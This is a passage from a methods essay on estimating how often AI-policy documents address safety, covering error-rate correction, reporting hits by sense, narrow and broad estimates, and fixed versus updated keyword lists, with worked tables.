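The sample must also use the same unit as the estimate. If a search wrongly matches 5% of passages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly match 64% of 20-passage documents. An analyst who used the 95% specificity measured on passages to correct a share of documents would therefore get a badly wrong estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of customer-service and similar transaction agents, makes this point about its own figures and presents its corrected rates only as rough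 illustrations.

That study also describes a batch in which the checker reported no defects. No correction could recover the true rate from a count of zero. The search for "safety" in the short names of federal AI proposals had a similar problem, because it found none of the six.

### What to report

A published estimate should show the hits by sense, because the total conceals what is driving a change. Suppose the 90 irrelevant hits in the original corpus consist of 40 documents on child protection, 30 on products and workplaces, and 20 on police and emergency services. Adding the 200 child-protection bills changes the results as follows:

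| Sense of "safety" | Hits in the original corpus | Hits after adding the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 70 | 70 |
| Child protection | 40 | 220 |
| Products and workplaces | 30 | 30 |
| Police and emergency services | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 340 |

The earlier rows show that all the growth was in child protection, but someone who saw only the last row would think that concern about AI safety had more than doubled.

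The analyst should also give a narrow and a broad estimate. Suppose only 40 of the 100 relevant documents contain operative text on catastrophic risk, and coders put another 30 under "unspecified". The narrow estimate counts only the 40 and is 4%, the main one counts all 100 and is 10%, and the broad one adds the 30 unspecified documents and is 13%. In real documents the difference can be larger. Of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 332 (49%) mention security vulnerabilities in AI systems, but only 73 (11%) cover them in detail.

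Coding more documents would narrow the margin of error but not this range, so the analyst should report the two separately.

For trends, the analyst should report two word lists, one that stays fixed and one that includes new terms. Each list must cover every year. An analyst who added "security" only from the year of the relabelling would show attention jumping from 16% to 33%. Used properly, the lists help to explain each other:

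| | Before the relabelling | After the relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list ("safety") | 16% | 12% |
| Updated list ("safety" or "security") | 33% | 33% |
| Estimate corrected with current error rates | 10% | 10% |

A fall in hits for the fixed list alone suggests that authors changed their vocabulary. If hits fall for both lists, attention may have declined, or authors may have switched to a term that neither list contains. The best way to find out which is to hand-code documents that have no hits.

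Finally, the report should state sensitivity, specificity and precision for each period and jurisdiction, with the number of documents behind each figure and the date of the coding. Many studies give only an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a single number. It doesn't count the documents that a search correctly leaves out, so a reader can't use it to work out specificity or correct the estimate. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) finds that publishing such scores gives little protection against biased results, but its simulations suggest that even a fairly inaccurate classifier can be useful if hand-coded documents are used to correct its errors.

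When a study doesn't publish error rates, readers can try out plausible ones. Hung and colleagues' language model classified 38 of the 684 documents, or 5.6%, as covering AI that pursues its own goals. Specificity can hardly be below 94.4%, because false positives alone would then exceed the observed share. If specificity is 95% and sensitivity 90%, the true share is only 0.7%. Raising specificity to 99% gives a true share of 5.1%, and also lowering sensitivity to 50% gives 9.3%. Until someone measures the error rates, the published figure is compatible with a true share of under 1% or over 9%. Hung and colleagues call for ways to carry classification errors through to the final estimates.
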